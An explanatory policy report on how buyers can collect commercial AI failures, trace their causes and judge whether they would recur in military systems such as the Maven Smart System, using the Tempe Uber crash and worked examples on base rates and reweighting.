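# Applying lessons from commercial AI failures to military AI

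## What commercial AI failures have to do with military systems

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in photographs, sort intelligence, compare plans, draft documents and steer drones. Much of this software comes from companies that sell the same or similar products to banks, hospitals and the public. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, according to Stanford University figures in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO.

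Commercial and military AI products overlap, so failures in commercial use can warn of failures in military use. A chatbot that invents a source for an office worker may also invent one for an intelligence analyst. But a failure may not carry over, because the military version may have different data and different users, and may face an enemy who is trying to fool it. Developers, buyers and overseers all have an interest in working out which failures carry over before anyone relies on the system. The United States is the best-documented military user.

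### Kinds of military AI

Image recognition, or computer vision, is software that finds and labels objects in pictures and video. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply it to drone footage. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that when the project began, analysts commonly spent sixteen-hour days watching video for small anomalies. Maven's engineers built models that went through the footage first and alerted an analyst when something of interest appeared.

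A decision-support system ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir, a data company, builds and which grew out of Project Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a targeting session. A vision model marks a possible target with a yellow box on a live satellite or drone feed, and the user selects it. The software proposes aircraft or other weapons to strike it. The user compares them by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people in its cell compared with the more than 2,000 staff the earlier one drew on.

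General-purpose models, also called foundation models, are the newest AI systems in military use. They are large models that developers train on broad data and people use for many tasks; ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all run on such models. The Pentagon offers several of them to its staff through an internal portal, GenAI.mil. Staff use the portal to ask questions, draft text and build agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. Some of these agents search the US Code for legislative requirements, according to Stanley, and others give guidance on the law of armed conflict.

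Autonomous vehicles and weapons both act on what their sensors detect, but weapons can go beyond navigation to select targets and use lethal force, with varying degrees of human involvement. The Pentagon's Swarm Forge project is developing semi-autonomous swarms. The company Anduril sells drones that can navigate hostile areas, communicate with one another, and potentially strike with little or no human input, according to *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026.

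In practice, a single military system can combine these kinds of AI. In the Maven Smart System, vision models mark objects, a recommendation algorithm ranks weapons, and a language model looks for patterns across thousands of detections. If a vision model mislabels a truck, the language model can repeat the error in a fluent paragraph about enemy movements.

### How commercial models reached the military

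Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir stepped in soon after, and the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, to classified networks through its platform, which can hold other companies' models. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first "frontier" company (a developer of the most advanced general-purpose models) to put its models on those networks.

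The Pentagon then made deals directly with AI companies. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though the companies may receive much less. The awards were "other transaction agreements", which mostly fall outside the federal purchasing rules. These agreements give both sides more flexibility, but GAO has found that they also risk reducing accountability and transparency.

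Stanley has since described the department as "a commercial-first organization". Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that he plans for the Pentagon to adopt commercial models, customise them with its own data, and build its own software only where it must. It will pay for a licence and leave development to the supplier. A buyer on these terms also gets whatever the supplier changes or adds. In a small civilian example from GAO, the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, acquired maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot no requirement had called for.

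GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon announced the addition of Grok and ChatGPT in August 2026. That September, James Mazol, a senior research official, said about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He said 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had since tried the portal, and about half a million seemed to use it almost daily. A headline two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), does not fit with Mazol's total. By either figure, more than half the workforce has used the portal.

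The next expansion was to classified networks. In May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would deploy their technology on them: Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the start-up Reflection, OpenAI, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some already had contracts and others were still settling the details. Until then, the department had relied on Anthropic as its only frontier vendor for these networks. Anthropic is not on the list because of a contract dispute.

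An executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term marks no technical milestone and leaves existing regulations unchanged. The "War Department" is likewise the Department of Defense under a name that Congress has not formally adopted.

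### The 2026 Iran campaign

Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran, used these systems on an unprecedented scale. The Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. Over 38 days the total reached 13,000, or about 340 a day.

Claude's role in this is harder to determine. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Brennan Center also relays reports that AI recommended, located and ranked targets, and assessed whether striking them was legal. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples. It seems well established that Claude was running inside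 Maven, but the published accounts do not make clear how many targets it proposed or how much the staff changed its list.

Usage figures give some idea of how heavily people relied on Maven. Peak daily traffic, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), rose by 4,425 per cent during the campaign and at one point reached about 20 billion, a spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Stanley describes the arrangement as a team in which machines process data quickly while people supply context and legal judgement. He has also said that he worries about mistakes. On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a school at Minab, reportedly because of outdated intelligence.

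### Incidents, failure modes and mechanisms

People use "AI failure" to mean several different things, and a military buyer who wants to learn from a failure has to know which kind it is.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. For example, an insurer might refuse a valid claim because the image model it uses to check photographs of damaged roofs missed a hole in a picture taken on a winter evening. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. After a dozen such claims, someone might notice that the model regularly misses damage in poor light. The mechanism is the causal chain that produces the failure, from design or data through to harm. In this example, the developer could have trained the model almost entirely on midday photographs, nobody tested it on darker ones, and the claims staff had stopped opening pictures that the model had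 passed.

Reports on military AI often describe how a system failed but not why. In 2024, Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 per cent of the time in good weather but only 30 per cent in snow, according to the Brennan Center. The drop could come from too few snowy pictures in the training data or from a sensor that copes badly with glare, and these problems would need different remedies.

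"Failure" can also mean that a project never delivered. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon's older technology programmes too often produced tools that were "obsolete upon arrival" or solved the wrong problem. The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 led to a July deadline for the first demonstrations of the department's priority AI projects, and Kane and Chaudhry say the department missed it. Such cases waste money and time. A buyer can learn about contracts and planning from them, but little about how a working system hurts people, because nobody came to depend on one. The insurer's model, by contrast, arrived on time, worked on most days, and was trusted by the staff. A count of AI failures that combines abandoned projects with harmful systems is a poor guide to danger.

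### The site-ranking tool

In a second invented example, an armed force licenses a commercial image model to scan satellite pictures of 10,000 sites (buildings, yards and compounds). Of these, 100 are military and 9,900 are civilian. The tool flags some sites, and analysts examine those and decide what to report. It is a decision-support system that uses image recognition.

The base rate, the share of all cases that belong to the category being sought, is 100 out of 10,000, or 1 per cent. A base rate this low can make accuracy figures misleading. A broken tool that flags nothing would be right about all 9,900 civilian sites and wrong about the 100 military ones, so its accuracy would be 99 per cent. A supplier's promise of "99 per cent accuracy" is therefore worthless here unless the supplier also states how many of the 100 military sites the tool finds and how many civilian sites it flags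 by mistake.

Several other things can go wrong with it:

- No satellite can photograph "military use" as such. The model scores what is visible, perhaps fences, antennas and parked trucks. These are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one really wants to know.
- The supplier may have built the model on summer pictures of ports, while the buyer points it at mountain towns in January. That is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets in use.
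- If analysts examine only flagged sites, and the supplier retrains the model on their findings, the tool's outputs shape the data it later receives. In such a feedback loop, a type of military site that the tool never flags may never enter the training data as military.
- An analyst may see washing lines and a playground in the picture and still pass the site on, because the tool gave it a high score. Automation bias is this tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even against other evidence.

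Suppose that the site-ranking tool and the insurer's roof checker use the same underlying model, and the armed force wants to learn from the insurer's failure. It first has to collect this case and others like it. GAO found that the Defense Department and three civilian agencies were not systematically collecting lessons even from their own AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. All four agreed to change this. Then someone has to diagnose the failure by tracing the refused claims back to the midday photographs.

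The buyer selects relevant cases with a transfer test, a set of questions for judging whether a failure in one setting could recur in another. If the tool will also receive pictures taken at dusk or in winter, the roof case stays on the list. The buyer can then specify what it wants, for example with a contract term setting the share of military sites the tool must find in poor light. It must then test whether the supplier has met that term. Engineers' measurements are one part of this testing. Red-teaming adds deliberate attempts to make the tool fail or misbehave, and in operational testing typical users work with it under realistic conditions, which here means tired analysts with a queue of pictures to review.

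After fielding the tool (that is, putting it into actual use), the force has to monitor it and be able to stop it, because seasons change and suppliers update their models. When the tool sends analysts to the wrong building, the supplier, the purchasing office or the commander has to account for the error, depending on what each had promised and known. Their findings then join the collection, alongside the insurer's roof case.

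## How to collect failures and find their causes

A buyer who wants to learn from commercial AI failures has to collect accounts of them from press reports, court files, official investigations and company records. News stories may be the first sign of a problem, but they rarely explain its cause. Official investigations can explain it in detail, but they may take more than a year and cover very few cases.

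### Where to look

The AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit launched in November 2020, is the most comprehensive public collection of AI failures. Anyone can submit a source, and human editors review it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules for inclusion. Editors must be able to say what happened and to whom. The harm must have happened or nearly happened, and it probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, so the database contains little about safeguards that work. The database also includes allegations, and editors do not rule on whether they are true.

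The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* by its founder, McGregor (2026). Each report is a source document, and several can describe one incident, so there are far fewer incidents than reports. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put the number of incidents at more than 1,200. Incident ID numbers had reached 1701 by November 2026, but the total is lower because editors merge duplicates and retire the spare numbers.

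The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that covers hazards as well as incidents, which makes it useful for early warnings. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of rights. The AI Incident Database records potential harms separately, as "issues", so totals from the two collections are not comparable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

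Accident investigations are the best source on causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes without assigning legal fault, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Uber gave investigators the car's data for the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

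Court records can reveal what a supplier and its customer never checked, but they depend on someone having the money and patience to sue. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Many lost hours although their health had not changed. Despite repeated complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann reports that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and gave wrong results for more than 19 per cent of beneficiaries.

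Buyers can learn from recalls about known defects in products already on sale, but recalls are less help with experimental software. The NTSB searched the federal recall database for the Tempe car and found nothing. Even if Volvo had recalled the car, it would have had no reason to mention the driving system that Uber had added.

Developers usually know the most about their own failures, but they have a strong reason not to write them down. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a frank account of a harm could become evidence against the company in court. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports instead, and a buyer can ask for those. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 only require developers to report the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities.

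### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The AI Incident Database depends on journalism, so it over-represents failures that make good stories. A more mundane failure, such as a roof inspection system missing holes on winter evenings, may never appear in it.

The entries also differ greatly in how much harm they cover. At least eleven record wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, while a single entry can cover an algorithm that harmed thousands of people. Editors may keep one entry for a whole campaign of harm and separate entries for events within it, so counting entries can count the same harm twice.

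The AI Incident Database has few military entries. In November 2026, its *United States military* page listed three incidents: a faked satellite image of a destroyed American radar, the strike on the school at Minab, and a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo. Other armed forces have their own entries, and editors may have filed some American cases under other names. Even so, three is very few for a department that uses AI so widely. Secrecy probably explains much of this, since the database can only include what someone has made public.

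The most serious gap is that nobody records the uses that went well. The number of published incidents depends on three quantities:

published incidents = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that become public

Suppose two suppliers offer versions of the site-ranking tool, and a search finds 12 published incidents for tool A and 3 for tool B. Customers have run 600,000 site checks with A and 50,000 with B. That gives 2 published incidents per 100,000 checks for A and 6 for B, so B looks three times worse despite having fewer incidents.

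Now suppose that half of A's failures become public but only a tenth of B's, because B runs on classified networks. The true totals are then 24 for A and 30 for B, or 4 and 60 failures per 100,000 checks. A buyer who relied on the published lists would have chosen B, which fails fifteen times as often as A.

The same problem affects trends over time. McGregor points out that self-driving cars are becoming safer per mile while covering more miles, so incidents could rise even as the technology improves. Aviation can measure its progress because it counts the miles, and its fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*. Buyers of most AI products have no such figure. A published incident still shows that a failure is possible, and a well-documented one may show how it happened.

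### Three ways of sorting causes

Hoffmann developed six categories from a close study of more than 200 incidents, then checked them on a random sample of 200. Three of them involve intent:

- harm by design, where the developer builds a system to do harm;
- misuse, where a user turns a system to harm against the developer's wishes;
- attacks on the AI system itself.

The other three are unintentional:

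- AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions and bias;
- failure of human oversight;
- integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in its setting.

The use of a gunfire detector in Chicago is an example of integration harm. It led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers then took longer to reach emergency calls.

AI failure was the most common category, with 89 of the 200 incidents, but it is broad enough to include both a worn sensor and a biased data set. Hoffmann puts AI targeting systems under harm by design, because their makers and users intend harm. That label fits a strike on a lawful target, but it would not describe the error if the same system helped to hit a school by mistake. Hoffmann allows an incident to have several categories, and a military buyer will often need a second. The scheme also leaves out harms that build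 up slowly, which could include analysts losing their skills as they rely on a tool.

*Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) is by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Its five headings are overtrust in AI, attacks that fool a system or extract its data, feedback loops, government dependence on "black box" vendors, and a gulf between developers ("wizards") and operators ("Muggles", or people without magic). To illustrate overtrust, MITRE describes a staged fire emergency in which 37 of 42 people kept following a robot that had passed obvious exits and got lost.

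MITRE's list is useful for understanding relations between supplier and customer, which Hoffmann's categories hardly touch. But it is a sample from a longer catalogue and predates the spread of chatbots. None of its five headings fits a model that outputs a made-up answer, or one that misreads a picture because its training data were poor.

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, interviewed 65 practitioners to find out why AI projects fail, according to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure*. RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) groups its findings under failures driven by leadership, failures driven from the bottom up, poor data, too little investment in infrastructure, and immature technology. The interviewees were data scientists and engineers, who may notice their managers' mistakes more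 readily than their own.

The causes of failure that RAND identifies help with planning a purchase, but they may not account for harm from a project that its owners consider a success. The Arkansas algorithm, for example, was finished and in daily use. RAND also cites an estimate that as many as 80 per cent of AI projects fail, but that figure doesn't measure how many systems cause harm.

### From event to mechanism: the Tempe crash

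On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. An employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Path it predicted | What happened |
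|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path | Car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Car continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, by turns | Stationary, or along the next lane | Car continued |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | Car continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | System planned to steer around her |
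| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | System detected an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | System sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Employee took the wheel at 39 mph |

The first lesson concerns perception. Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian. Yet Uber's test drivers said they routinely met people doing this, and the company trained them for it. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, which makes the system less dependent on correct labels.

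The braking system, by contrast, worked as its designers intended. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second when a situation called for hard braking. It did not warn the driver when that second began. If the maximum braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, and had not fully replaced what it did. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, its braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo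 had an interest in the result, but an independent track test in Britain also found that the standard car would have stopped in time or slowed sharply.

The safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine closely because it seldom fails. Investigators have found similar inattention in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

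Uber had also made such inattention more likely to go unnoticed. About five months before the crash, it began testing with one employee in each car instead of two. Cameras faced the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. In the eleven months to February 2018, the company had caught 18 other drivers breaking its phone rules. It had no safety division and no manager who worked only on safety.

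The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. A buyer who recorded only the probable cause would conclude that the remedy is to ban phones. The three classifications would add the labels AI failure, overtrust and poor leadership, but a buyer could not get directly from those labels to the one-second delay or the disabled Volvo brakes, so a useful record has to include each step that led to the crash.

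### A record form for buyers

CSET's *AI Incident Collection* advises that incident data should serve clear goals and provide information people can act on. A buyer's goal is to judge whether a failure could recur and what might stop it. The form below is filled in from the AI Incident Database entry on the ship case, and the gaps show what the buyer would still have to find out.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
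|---|---|---|
| Event | What happened, where and when | In spring 2026 a US special operations analyst used a chatbot to study intelligence on a Chinese ship. The resulting report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme |
| Harm or near harm | Who suffered, or what prevented harm | Near harm: aircraft were in the air for an interception when officials rechecked the report and called it off |
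| System | Product, version, supplier and task | Unnamed chatbot, used for intelligence analysis |
| Evidence | Type and number of sources; what is proven and what is alleged | One report; alleged |
| Conditions | Data, users, workload and surroundings | Unknown |
| Causal chain | Each step from design or data to harm, with guesses marked | Chatbot error, analyst's report, launch of aircraft; reason for the error unknown |
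| Safeguards | What should have caught the error, and why it did or did not | A recheck caught it late; earlier checks unknown |
| Exposure | Number of similar uses in the same period | Unknown |
| Remedy | What changed, and evidence that it worked | Unknown |
| Next step | Who can fill the gaps | Ask the command for the analyst's prompts, the source documents and the chatbot's answers |

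## How to decide whether a failure could recur in military use

A good record explains one failure in one place. To judge whether it could recur in military use, a buyer can apply the transfer test, which consists of five questions:

1. Is the mechanism present in the military system?
2. Do the conditions that trigger it occur in military use?
3. Would anyone notice the failure?
4. Who would correct it?
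5. How severe is the harm, and can anyone reverse it?

The test combines questions from the literature on causal inference, the types of military AI, and how institutions correct their mistakes. It is not an official standard, and because the combination is new, it has no track record of predicting failures.

The buyer can reach one of four verdicts: the failure carries over, it carries over in changed form, it does not carry over, or the answer is unknown and someone must test it. The verdict depends mostly on the answers to the questions about mechanism and conditions, and the other answers help the buyer decide how urgently to act. An "unknown" verdict should come with a specific test and a date, because otherwise people will tend to treat it as "does not carry over".

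### Is the mechanism present?

The lesson that "AI makes mistakes" is too vague to apply to military systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the systems that armed forces use or may soon use, and argues that criticism of one type need not apply to another. For example, Clearview AI's face recognition software could match the wrong person, and could do so more often for some ethnic groups. Primer's software, which translates and summarises intercepted speech, raises few concerns about errors linked to people's appearance, but it could flag a harmless expression as suspicious if its developer trained it on too little of a local dialect.

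Two products that use language models can fail in different ways. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool, mainly uses its model to find relevant policy documents, while an office chatbot uses one to write answers, so it can make things up. A buyer who has read about chatbots inventing court cases has little reason to reject GAMECHANGER for that, but should still check whether the tool misses relevant rules.

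Wood and colleagues are right that the label "AI" is a poor guide to what can go wrong, but the same cause of failure can appear in very different systems. They point out that software for predicting aircraft repairs may learn too little about the worst breakdowns, because a crash can destroy the data along with the aircraft. The insurer's roof checker learned too little about evening pictures. One model uses maintenance logs and the other uses photographs, but both lack important cases in their training data.

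A buyer should check whether the causes of the commercial failure are also present in the military product. It can list each step that led to the failure and ask the supplier whether the military product has the same step. If both products use the same underlying model, the buyer should assume that the causes are present until a test shows otherwise.

The supplier's label for a product is not enough to show whether a failure could recur in military use. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that regulators should judge military systems by how they behave. They note that terms such as "human-in-the-loop" can mislead, since some attack drones switch between human-authorised and autonomous modes depending on the mission.

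### Do the triggering conditions occur?

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a statistical method for part of this question. They study "transportability", meaning when a finding from one population holds in another. They complain that researchers usually list threats to a finding and rarely state the assumptions under which it would carry over. Listing threats looks prudent and avoids the criticism that a stated assumption invites. Discussions of military AI can fall into the same habit when they point out, correctly, that war is different but don't identify which differences affect the failure in question, which a buyer needs to know.

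Their simplest example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of a given age in the same way in both cities, the researcher can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by the share of New Yorkers in that group. The same formula works for failures:

new failure rate = sum over conditions of (failure rate in that condition × its new frequency)

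Suppose the site-ranking tool mislabels 5 per cent of clear images and 40 per cent of obscured ones. In the supplier's trial, 90 per cent of the images were clear. The armed force expects only 40 per cent of its own images to be clear, because it will be working in winter.

| | Clear images | Obscured images | Failure rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's trial | 5% × 0.90 = 4.5% | 40% × 0.10 = 4% | 8.5% | 91.5% |
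| Military use | 5% × 0.40 = 2% | 40% × 0.60 = 24% | 26% | 74% |

The model is the same in both rows. If it errs equally often on military and civilian sites, a scan of 10,000 sites would produce about 2,600 wrong labels instead of the 850 expected from the supplier's trial. The buyer can do this calculation before signing a contract, but it needs the supplier's failure rate for each condition as well as the overall average, and a realistic estimate of its own mix of images.

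The formula works only if the failure rate within each condition stays the same in the new setting. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail in a variation on the two-city example. Suppose the researchers recorded only language proficiency, which is related to age, and not age itself. New Yorkers with a given level of proficiency may be much older than people in Los Angeles with the same level. If age determines how people respond to the treatment, the Los Angeles result for that level will be wrong for New York.

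"Obscured" can be just as misleading. In the supplier's trial it may have meant haze or thin cloud. In a war it may also mean camouflage nets, which an enemy puts up to hide what analysts look for. The 60 per cent figure comes from cloudy pictures, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for nets.

An enemy can also lower accuracy on clear images. Suppose it learns that the tool relies on antennas and parked trucks, so it hides its trucks and puts dummy antennas on empty warehouses. Accuracy falls from 95 to 80 per cent on clear images and from 60 to 30 per cent on obscured ones. With the winter mix, overall accuracy is (0.40 × 80%) + (0.60 × 30%) = 50 per cent. A buyer who reweighted the supplier's figures would still expect 74 per cent.

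If the enemy moves its equipment on cloudy days, only the frequency of each condition changes, and the buyer can put the new frequencies into the formula. But if the enemy changes the failure rate within a condition, the buyer needs new measurements, preferably from testers who try to fool the tool. Those measurements can go out of date when the enemy adapts again. Banks and email providers also face opponents who adapt, so failures of fraud and spam filters may be a better guide here than the insurer's roof pictures.

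Even without an enemy, an AI system can perform badly in conditions that its training data covered. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. As they keep adjusting it to do well there, it may get worse in the tropics, and the European results would not show this. The Pentagon's usual technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 to 9, does not solve the problem. A system can reach level 7 with a prototype in an operational environment, but Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI model at that level can still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

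Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark each place where the population in an experiment might differ from the population in a new setting. Leaving a place unmarked means assuming that the mechanism there is the same in both. If a researcher marks every place, the two populations have no known mechanism in common, and the experiment is no help in the new setting. A military buyer could diagram the steps from satellite to analyst's report in the same way, marking the camera, the weather, the buildings, the enemy and the analysts wherever they differ from the commercial case. The buyer should have evidence that each unmarked step works the same way in both cases.

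People can differ between settings as much as pictures do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets changed theirs a little over half as often as the civilians.

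The researchers suggest that military training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets needed advice less, since they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The study gives a buyer a reason not to assume that civilian figures on reliance apply unchanged to soldiers, but it does not show how tired officers would behave in a real campaign.

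### Would anyone notice, and who would correct it?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that market forces and regulation can often make companies take safety seriously. They think poor safety helped cause two commercial failures in self-driving cars. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company was eventually forced to sell it. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, a more cautious rival.

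They acknowledge that this has worked much less well for social media. After a car crash, it is fairly easy to see which product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Harm from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to attribute. Researchers still disagree about it, and regulators have been slow to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that need deeper study. A buyer therefore cannot cite their account as evidence that an armed force will correct its mistakes in the same way, or cite the exclusion as evidence that it won't.

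Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at West Point but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* that the usual corrections for AI failures are weaker in the military, partly because incentives differ. Hospitals adopt AI slowly, in part because doctors may be liable if an unproven tool harms a patient. Militaries have more reason to hurry, because even small advantages matter in war and each side fears that the other will adopt AI first. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also calls for a funding review of exercises that make too little use of AI.

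Commercial and military failures also harm different people. A company that rushes out a bad hiring tool may lose money and face lawsuits. When a military project fails, taxpayers bear the loss, and an error in a weapon may kill civilians. Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" programme lets foreign companies test weapons at the front, where Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk.

Sullivan argues that even a system that makes no mistakes can shift harm onto civilians. With AI tools, Israel's forces went from identifying about 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The laws of war require attackers to weigh expected civilian harm separately for each strike, so a much longer list of lawful targets can lead to many more civilian deaths even if each strike is lawful.

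Secrecy makes military errors harder to find. A judge may notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, and a rejected job applicant can sue. But military data is often classified, and the government can invoke state secrets in court. Errors are also hard to find because often nobody knows for certain what was at a site, and those involved are under pressure to report success. Military researchers found that misidentification led to about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012.

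Sullivan's points about secrecy and costs are persuasive, but the contrast with civilian life is too sharp. In Arkansas, it took a lawsuit to uncover the fault in the home-care software. The US military also isn't simply racing ahead with AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that slow adoption, including testing requirements and oversight. Testing and oversight are also safeguards, so removing them to speed up adoption would make Sullivan's description more accurate.

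It can be unclear who is responsible for correcting a fault, even when leaders say they want reliable systems. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, which includes ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars for national security AI. According to War on the Rocks, the memorandum did not say which office would be responsible for assurance or provide money for it. The operator may not be the right person to fix a fault, since Jeffrey Ding traces military software accidents partly to how armed forces buy and develop software.

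A buyer should ask who would notice each particular error, because general arguments about institutions are of limited use. When the insurer's model misses a hole in a roof, the homeowner notices the leak and complains. When the site-ranking tool misses a military site, analysts never open the picture, and the people at the site have good reason to keep quiet. The force would learn of the error only if someone examined a sample of unflagged sites or found the site by other means. An analyst is much more likely to notice a civilian site that the tool has flagged by mistake, but only if there is time to examine it properly.

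The buyer should then write down who can fix each kind of error. An analyst can reject a flag, but perhaps only the supplier can retrain the model and only a commander can suspend its use. If nobody with the power to act would hear about the error, the buyer should assume it will continue.

### How severe is the harm, and can anyone reverse it?

How much an error matters depends on what people do with the output. Wood and colleagues note that a system for analysing intelligence and one for nominating targets may make the same mistake, but the consequences are far greater when the system nominates targets. Similarly, Browne and Bailey say that whether a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable depends on whether the model controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations.

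Even a recommendation may quickly lead to irreversible harm. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim can pay it later with interest. If the site-ranking tool flags a school and an analyst rejects the flag, the analyst loses a few minutes. If the analyst accepts it and the school ends up on a target list, only the checks between that list and the strike remain as safeguards. A buyer can judge reversibility by following the output to the last point where someone could stop the harm, then asking how long that person would have to act. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials rechecked the intelligence report while the aircraft were in the air.

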